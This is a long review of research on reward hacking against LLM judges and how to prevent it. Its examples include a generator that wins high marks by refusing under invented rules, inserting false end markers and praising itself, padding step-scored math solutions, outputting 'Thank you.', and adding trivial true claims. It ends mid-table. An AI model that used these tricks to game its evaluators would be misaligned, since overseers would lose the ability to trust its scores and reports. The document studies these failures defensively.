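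In one case, the user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. In its written reasoning, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, and found nothing adversarial in the answer. It gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues had already instructed the judge to give very poor marks to answers crafted to win a high score, after seeing similar tricks in early experiments. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

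The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline model's. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the Llama generator scored 89.6 percent, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. On the other set of prompts, mostly hard technical questions, it scored 39.1 percent. The other two generators did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

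A judge that compares two answers was no safer. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Judging every pair takes more computation, because eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long. The Llama generator again did well with a reasoning judge and hacked a non-reasoning one. Against the reasoning judge, it learned to insert false markers for the end of the text, praise its own answer, and add requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and a rival's probably would not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own. The generator scored 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the hard prompts, where it almost matched o3.

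Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge is effective only if it has access to the gold judge's reasoning and uses enough reasoning effort. But "effective" here means that the gold judge gave the generators high marks, and in the outputs they examined, the generators had earned those marks by deception. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges' errors, says the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold judge.

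The experiments don't distinguish between two possible explanations. Distillation may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skills, so a generator that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. That would explain why the two 4B judges had such different results despite similar agreement. Alternatively, longer reasoning may defeat simple tricks, so the generator learns only tricks that work on many judges. GPT-4.1's errors favor the second explanation, although GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI.

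### What a stronger referee can establish

A generator can learn to fool the gold judge too, so reports that a method prevents hacking are less reliable than reports of hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues found little growth in false credit with a strong training judge, but their count would have missed any trick that fooled even one of their three panel models. Reports that a new reward raised a generator's Arena-Hard score call for the same caution, unless someone has read the answers.

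Simple checks would have caught the refusals. A word counter that excluded the text after the false ending would have failed the refusal to write a 350-word essay, and a search for refusals would have found them on harmless prompts. The sudden rise in gold marks late in training was another warning, as was an 8-billion-parameter model outscoring much larger ones at creative writing. The gold judge's reasoning did not prevent the wrong mark, but a person who read it could see that the mark depended on a rule that did not exist.

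### Explaining before or after the verdict

Liu and colleagues compared judges trained to reason with judges trained not to. Another option, which needs no further training, is to ask an existing judge for a short explanation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by training generators against rubric judges that gave each verdict in one of three formats: an analysis followed by the verdict, the verdict alone, or the verdict followed by an explanation.

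The experiments used GRPO to train two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The larger gpt-oss-120b then used rubrics to grade the trained generators' answers on two medical and two scientific tests. The table averages these scores over the generators and tests.

| Format of each verdict | Judge: Qwen2.5-3B | Judge: gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
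| Analysis, then verdict | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Verdict only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Verdict, then explanation | 35.9 | 35.3 |

Giving the verdict before explaining it scored best or tied for best in 12 of the 16 combinations of generator, judge and test. But the advantage came almost entirely from the weaker judge, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken analysis and then follow it to the wrong verdict. The format hardly mattered with gpt-oss-20b, which is built to reason before it replies and so may have worked through the answer in every format.

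Judges that explained after scoring, the best format, were also more lenient than judges that analyzed first. They recognized more of the criteria that an answer met, but they also passed more that it did not meet. These errors give a generator more false credit to exploit. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the finished generators and did not track false credit during training, so it is unclear whether the small gain would last in a longer run.

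Tests that involve no training also give mixed results. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard comparisons, many weaker judges got much worse, while a few of the best models were unaffected or improved slightly.

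A generator can exploit a weak judge even when the judge explains its verdicts. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, explained every verdict, and the generator still learned to exploit it.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

One weakness of reasoning judges comes from how developers train them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that developers usually show the judge two answers and reward it for picking the one people preferred. Every token of the reasoning then receives the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the choice.

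A judge choosing between only two texts can often be right by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared this task with mathematics, where a model rarely reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning because there are so many possible answers. When the same models compared two texts, they frequently chose the right one but gave a flawed critique.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how common this is. They split human experts' reasons for their preferences into separate points, typically three to seven per comparison. Each judge listed its own reasons, and a language model matched them one to one with the experts' points. A judge's *rationale consistency* is the average share of the experts' points that its reasons matched. The best of 19 models scored about 40 percent. o3-mini scored almost half as high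 as o3, although the two chose the right answer about equally often.

In one comparison, the user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the answer that the expert preferred. The o3 model checked the lengths and noticed that the other answer never named the product. The reasons quoted from o3-mini included the winning answer's use of emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters. A judge that reasons like o3-mini is right about this pair, but would also reward a generator for merely claiming to comply.

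Training on verdicts alone made the problem worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared it with a reward that also depends on the reasons:

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (score for the reasons)

The score for the judge's reasons is higher when the ones that match an expert's points come early in the list. Each matching reason contributes the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of expert points. If the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the third and fourth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21.

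| Judge | Experts' points found: general tasks | Experts' points found: creative writing | Reasons that only praise one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Trained on verdicts | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

The judge trained on verdicts alone increasingly praised the winner without comparing it to the loser. Its accuracy on the training task was almost the same as that of the judge trained on reasons as well, so a developer who watched only the verdicts would have missed the decline in its reasoning. On two harder tests of judges, adding reasons to the training raised average accuracy from 76.8 to 82.9 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3 to 84.6 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. Rewarding only the reasons led the judge to give verdicts that contradicted them.

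Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the 30-billion-parameter judges to train generators. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the generator scored 41.1 percent before this training, 62.0 percent after training against the verdict-only judge, and 69.1 percent after training against the judge that had also learned from reasons. On the hard prompts, the two trained generators scored 19.1 and 21.2 percent respectively. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only judge was easier to game on creative prompts, which often contain requirements such as word limits. That is plausible, but the 7-point gain on creative prompts comes from the same set of prompts on which the refusing Llama generator scored 89.6 percent. Unless the answers are checked for similar tricks, the gain is weak evidence that the generator hacked its judge less. The method also needs reasons written by human experts,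 which are expensive to collect.

### Do explanations show what decided the score?

A judge can give the same reasons as an expert even when those reasons did not produce its verdict. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what influenced the decision. The usual test is to change an irrelevant feature of the input, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature.

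Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. The texts were either answers to factual questions or short stories. The researchers falsely labelled one text as dating from 2025 and the other as dating from 1950, then repeated the test with the labels swapped. The shift in the table is how much more often the judge chose the first text when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950.

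| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: reasons that mention the date | Stories: shift | Stories: reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

Anyone relying on GPT-4o's explanations would conclude that the date had no influence. Across all the kinds of label, including the author's supposed education, age, gender and ethnicity, the average shift was 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, yet explanations mentioned the labels less often for stories (2 percent against 10). This is a concern for training on open-ended writing, where developers depend most on model judges.

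Mentioning a label in an explanation also doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict. On factual answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations, but swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so these explanations could not have guided the decision. The results therefore apply to judges that explain afterwards, and are weaker evidence about judges that reason first.

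Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, studied ways to make judges set out evidence before giving a verdict. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words, so the correct verdict was a tie. In one method, the judge gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In another, it was told to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the last, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not change these notes and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

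The researchers then padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table gives the range over the five judges. The last two columns show how far the judges' choices moved towards the altered summary.

| Method | Ties on the original pairs | Shift towards padding | Shift towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | about 0% | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
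| List of criteria | 71–84% | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Quoted evidence first | 82–94% | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

The list of criteria helped the judges recognize ties, but made them more easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency, and averaging can't remove an error that the criteria share. They describe the method as reasoning before the verdict, but the prompt they print has the judge give its verdict before explaining it. The result may therefore be due more to the criteria than to reasoning.

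Fixing the evidence first almost eliminated both effects. The method resembles the regrading by Wang, Shi and colleagues, in which a judge that had to quote supporting passages withdrew much of the credit for empty claims. But Tapwal and colleagues' judge usually declared a tie, which makes it hard to sway, and most of these tests used summaries of equal content, so they don't show how well the method detects real differences in quality. Frequent ties would also give GRPO less to reinforce. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. They also trained no generators against the method, so nobody knows whether a generator would learn to satisfy it by supplying quotable passages.

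Using another model to check the explanations brings back the original problem. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. A randomly chosen faithful explanation received a higher rating than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 54 to 56 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. One of the judges did far better when asked a more specific question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. It ranked an explanation for which this was true above one for which it was false about 96 percent of the time.

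## Scoring each step or each factual claim

A rubric splits the standard for an answer into criteria, but the judge's verdicts are usually combined into one reward for the whole answer. A developer can instead divide the answer into sentences, reasoning steps or factual claims and have the judge score each piece. With a single reward, a sound explanation and a flattering last line receive the same advantage, and scoring them separately addresses this. But it also gives the generator something new to exploit, because the generator controls how many pieces its answer has and where each one ends, whereas the number of criteria in a rubric is fixed.

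### Rewards for separate sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this early on, in two tasks. In the first, GPT-2 continued web texts that tend to provoke toxic language, and a classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1. The holistic reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The sentence-level reward was the toxicity before each sentence minus the toxicity after it. When these differences are added up, all the ratings except the first and last cancel, so the total, like the holistic reward, depends only on the finished text. The two rewards differ only in how they assign credit within the text.

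With better-placed rewards, the most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.081, compared with 0.130 under the holistic reward and 0.192 before training. However, the same classifier supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so part of the improvement could come from exploiting the classifier.

In the second task, a model answered questions from supplied passages. People marked three kinds of error in its answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a judge on each. The relevance judge added or subtracted 0.3 for each part of a sentence, the factuality judge added or subtracted 0.5 for each sentence, and the completeness judge scored the whole answer. The next table shows the results of leaving one judge out. The first two scores are the shares of pieces in which the judges found no error.

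| Judges used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 1.05 |
| No relevance judge | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 1.85 |
| No factuality judge | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 0.81 |
| No completeness judge | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 0.97 |

Without the relevance judge, the generator copied long stretches of the passages, possibly because the reward formula gave every accurate sentence 0.5 whether or not it was relevant to the question. Without the factuality judge, the generator answered directly and invented facts. Even with all three judges, raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of relevant pieces from 42.5 to 63.7 percent but lowered the share of accurate sentences from 86.0 to 76.0 percent.

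Human raters preferred the generator trained with all three judges in 30.5 percent of comparisons and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5 percent, and called the rest ties. The advantage is modest, but its measurement doesn't rely on the judges used in training.

### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

A *process reward model* is a judge that scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem. The argument for scoring steps is that the final answer is weak evidence of whether each step is correct. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a judge check every step in about 1,000 solutions. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9 percent were correct. Training on final answers alone reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those correct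 ones.

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so training raises the total. The table compares this rule with taking the lowest score, using four invented answers to one problem.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus three restatements | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
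| Four restatements, then a faulty solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores ranks the padded solution, and even the faulty one, above the concise solution. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes, because restating the problem is a correct step. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding and puts the faulty solution well below the correct one. But it ranks "Thank you." first, because a single harmless remark has no weak step.

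*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported the padding problem in training, where generators could earn an excessive total reward by repeating unnecessary steps. It proposed two remedies that still add up the step rewards but limit the total. Clip gives most steps a reward of 0 and only poor steps a negative reward, so an extra step can't raise the total. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. As with the toxicity ratings, the intermediate scores cancel when added, so a longer chain no longer earns more.

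### Training on the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) directly compared the sum and the minimum in *Stop Summation*. Their minimum rule credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps no credit. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using a process reward model trained on human labels.

With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. In one solution that Cheng and colleagues analyzed, the first three steps set out a plan and scored well, while several of the six steps that carried it out were wrong. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the faulty work less likely, which teaches a generator to write plans without solving the problems.

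With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved model's five scores averaged 48.3 percent, though Cheng and colleagues print 49.3. A generator trained on final answers alone also averaged 48.3, so step scores did as well without known answers. Hacking still began at step 270, when the step judge's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied only on the step judge.

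The generator had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The judge scores each step using only the text up to that point, regardless of whether anything follows, so it gave these outputs high scores. A variant of the method compared each step with the average step in other answers. This penalized answers with more steps, so the generator put its whole solution into one very long step.

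Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept the generator from hacking the judge and raised average accuracy by 5 points, to 53.3 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On two other starting models, the known answers added 2 and 3 points.

### Newer step judges

Later judges have the same weaknesses. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only a step judge's scores. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent, and they attribute about 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. With one judge, from Skywork, the reward was the score of the last step, and the generator wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With the other, from Qwen, the reward was the lowest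 step score, and the generator avoided errors by writing very little. The problems were far too hard for this generator, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin saw exploitation only on hard prompts.

Better labels may change the exploit without ending it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a judge on step labels from a second judge, which had learned without human step labels, instead of on human ones. The generator stopped producing trivial answers but exploited the new judge by writing the full solution as one long step.

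A judge can also check each step and then give a single verdict on the solution, which leaves no step scores to add up. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used this verdict as the reward, but only if the answer followed a fixed format with nothing after the final result. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 34.5 percent on six benchmarks. Training with this reward raised its score to 47.4 percent when the judge explained its verdict on each step, and to 44.1 percent when it didn't. Training on known answers gave 43.9 percent. These benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gains are better evidence than higher marks from another judge.

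Rahman and colleagues also tried adding the share of correct steps to the reward. Using a share limits the benefit of padding, but the generator can still raise it by moving the boundaries between steps. If three of four steps are correct, splitting each correct step in two raises the share from 3/4 to 6/7 without changing a word.

### Tying rubric criteria to steps

Xie and colleagues combined the two kinds of decomposition. Their judge checks each criterion in a rubric and identifies the reasoning step that the criterion applies to. Only the words in that step receive the reward. The criteria cover expected steps, common mistakes and unusually good ideas. The total reward available for each type is fixed, so writing more steps can't raise the maximum reward, whereas it can when a judge scores every step.

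They compared this method with a reward that gives the whole answer one rubric score. Both methods also rewarded correct final answers. For an 8-billion-parameter generator, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5 percent with step-level credit and 69.0 percent with whole-answer credit. For a 32-billion-parameter generator, the averages were 75.8 and 73.1 percent. Because both methods used the same rubrics and judge, the difference comes from assigning credit to individual steps instead of the whole answer.

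Xie and colleagues also argue that whole-answer rubric scores reward visible effort, so the generator keeps rechecking its work. They counted an answer as looping if it had more than 20 phrases of self-correction, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs. Under whole-answer scores, 48.1 percent of answers looped, compared with 26.5 percent under step-level credit. But the untrained model looped in 56.8 percent of its answers, so the rate fell in both cases. The number of self-correction phrases is better evidence for the claim, since it rose from 0.9 per answer before training to 25.4 with whole-answer scores and 14.8 with step-level credit. The comparison leaves out a generator trained on final answers alone, which might also have learned to recheck its work.

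The method works only because it compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other answers. Without this comparison, criteria that every answer met still earned a reward, the generator put all its reasoning into one step, and average accuracy was only 56.8 percent.

Xie and colleagues normalize the rubric and final-answer rewards separately, which they say prevents gaming the rubric from inflating an answer's overall advantage. But they then add the two. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so a wrong one gets an advantage of −1 from the final-answer reward. If the judge falsely credits one of its steps and no corresponding step in the other answers, that step gets +1.73 from the rubric. The total is +0.73, so training reinforces the step. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3 percent of criteria and, where both named a step, on 80.7 percent of the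 steps, so it could make such errors.

### The share of claims that are true

Factual writing is naturally scored claim by claim. A language model splits an answer into short claims, looks for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports it. The score is usually *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the total. The table shows how an invented biography could raise this score without getting anything more right about its subject.

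| Version of the biography | Supported claims | All claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| Adds ten trivial claims, such as "She was a person" | 24 | 30 | 80% |
| Repeats ten safe claims in other words | 24 | 30 | 80% |
| Keeps one safe claim | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how much trivial and repeated claims can raise scores. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to write uninformative or repetitive biographies. The model's normal biographies scored 54.0 percent on FActScore, a widely used measure of precision, while the uninformative ones scored 83.0 percent and the repetitive ones 78.0 percent. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached 82.2 percent with uninformative text.

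Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count before calculating precision. It drops claims that already follow from trivial ones, such as the claim that the subject exists, and never counts both claims when one implies the other. Where claims overlap, it favors the more informative ones, measured by −log P, where P is the claim's probability given only the trivial facts. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. With CORE, the three kinds of Mistral biography scored 49.6, 36.2 and 21.9 percent, and GPT-2's uninformative text scored 0.7 percent.

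Jiang and colleagues wrote these exploits into the training examples and did not train a generator against CORE, so a generator might find others. CORE also doesn't penalize omissions, since an answer with one informative, true claim still has a precision of 100 percent. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this problem in training, where the generator avoided errors by giving very brief answers. Rewarding it for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly increased it but reduced accuracy.

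### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, added two terms to precision. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. When an early generator was asked who Leon Wildes was, its response identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues added the third term after this response.

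They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO under several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
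| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version trained for precision and detail had the highest precision, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term reversed this, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone. Unsupported claims also fell by half, whereas rubric training had increased incorrect claims.

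Training on precision alone did not make the answers less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may partly explain this, because an answer with one true claim scores only 0.5, while an answer with ten true claims scores 0.91.

The relevance term is also easy to outweigh. With μ at 0.1 and no detail term, the original biography in the earlier example scores 14/21 + 0.1, or 0.767, if the judge prefers it to the reference. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the first term to 24/31, or 0.774, so the longer version scores higher even if it loses the whole relevance bonus. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran the method and found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant true claims and that the relevance term contributed little. But such claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answered at length, so this reward isn't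 their only cause.

Chen and colleagues used versions of the same fact-checking procedure for training and testing, though with different models, and did not have people check the results. The precision figures may therefore partly reflect exploitation of the fact-checker.

### What finer units remove and what they add

Scoring each step or claim separately keeps a wrong step from gaining credit from a correct final answer, and a false claim from gaining credit from the good paragraph around it. But the generator can then exploit the number of pieces and the boundaries between them. If the scores are added up, it gains by padding. If only the lowest score counts, it gains by saying almost nothing. If the score is the fraction of pieces judged correct, it gains by adding safe filler or leaving out anything doubtful. Judging the pieces more accurately would not prevent most of this, because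 padding and filler can be correct. "She was a person" is a true claim, and a step that restates the problem contains no error.

The more successful remedies therefore bring back some judgment of the whole answer, such as checking it against a known result or comparing it with a reference. A rubric that lists what the answer should contain can also serve this purpose. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both the truth of an answer's claims and its coverage of a checklist of facts. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines rubric coverage with precision, the share of the answer's pieces that are both correct and necessary. It uses a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. With equal weights, an answer with 90 percent coverage and 30 percent precision scores 0.45, compared with 0.60 for an answer with 60 percent on both. An ordinary average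 would give both answers 0.60.

This rule penalizes both padding and omission, but the judge now has to decide which pieces are necessary. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the relevance judge was right about only 69.6 percent of pieces. In a sample of 20, its mistakes all concerned background information, which only some readers need.

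## Revising the criteria before and during training

Most of the training runs described so far kept the same criteria throughout. If the generator finds a shortcut to satisfying a fixed criterion, every later update can reinforce it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a generator that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the rest of the answer says.

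Criteria that recur across prompts are the main concern, because a trick that satisfies one of them keeps earning reward. The generators in this study went through their training prompts about 1.3 times, so a criterion written for a single prompt came up only once or twice. To reduce such exploitation, developers have tried leaving out criteria at random, adding new ones during training, and looking for weaknesses in the rubric before training starts.

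### Leaving out criteria at random

In rubric dropout, the program removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at every training step and always keeps at least three. With m equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that it drops, the reward is

reward = (m₁w₁c₁ + … + m_K w_K c_K) / (m₁w₁ + … + m_K w_K)

As before, w is a criterion's weight and c is the judge's verdict. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Within a step, the method scores all answers to a prompt on the same selected criteria. Otherwise, an answer scored on easy criteria could beat a better one scored on hard criteria.

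It is less obvious why this should reduce hacking. Averaged over all possible selections, dropout multiplies every answer's lead over its group by 1 − f, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes a common factor like this. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore keeps its share of the average reward, but its reward becomes more erratic. Before that division, the variance that dropout adds to an answer's lead is

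f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions of the criteria to the lead)

Suppose one answer leads by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. With f at 0.5, both leads average 0.5, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.025 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. They offer this only as an intuition, and such noise should mostly cancel over many prompts.

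Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more. Suppose answers' scores vary three times as much on one criterion as on another, and the two scores are uncorrelated. If both criteria are always used, the first has three times as much influence on the advantage. If the program drops each criterion independently half of the time, the second sometimes determines the advantage alone, and the ratio of their average influence falls to about 1.5. Dropout would then spread the training pressure more evenly over the criteria.

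### How much random omission helped

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the models on the hard subset of HealthBench and on ResearchQA, whose rubrics differ from those used in training.

In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model and no dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score on the same test rose to 72 percent. The table gives each run's peak gold score, followed by its average over steps 400 to 600.

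| Field | Parameters | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

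Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In the 8B science runs, the gold score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage persisted when the researchers extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data.

False credit, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected, was also lower late in the 8B science runs, at 29.5 percent with half the criteria dropped compared with 37.3 percent without dropout. The improvement was largest on criteria that call for substance. At step 600, the gold judge accepted 55.9 percent of the science criteria that required a comparison, compared with 41.9 percent without dropout.

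Most of these figures come from single runs. In the only repeated setting, the medical 4B model with half the criteria dropped, two runs had late gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1. The 3.1-point difference is larger than any medical gain in the table, and the lower score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The evidence is stronger in science, where the 8B model gained 7 points. Variation between runs also makes the best dropout rate uncertain. In the medical 8B runs, every rate from 20 to 50 percent scored at least as well as no dropout, while 60 percent scored 0.5 points worse.

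Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and the program drops each with probability 0.5, it removes the requirement completely only 12.5 percent of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time. Yang and colleagues report gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and model size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later runs of the medical 4B setting, which was repeated, and in the earlier runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

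### Adding criteria as the generator changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds new criteria to a rubric during training, whereas random omission can only vary the existing ones. Suppose a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this gets 9 points whether it also includes a needless fact about solubility in acid or a useful remark about how specific the test is.

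Their method pairs answers from the current generator with answers from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the generator from the previous step. For each prompt, o3-mini reads eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria, which the program adds to the rubric before the update. One of these criteria requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration".

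Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. The difference between the average update from the rubric and the average update from true quality is then at most

C × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where C depends on how strongly the generator's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the proof assumes correct verdicts and correct weights, so it covers omissions and not false credit. A new criterion that rewards something irrelevant would add an error of its own.

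The table compares ways of extending the human-written rubrics. The model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The first three columns give win rates after training on general prompts, and the last gives accuracy after training on expert science and mathematics prompts.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
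|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
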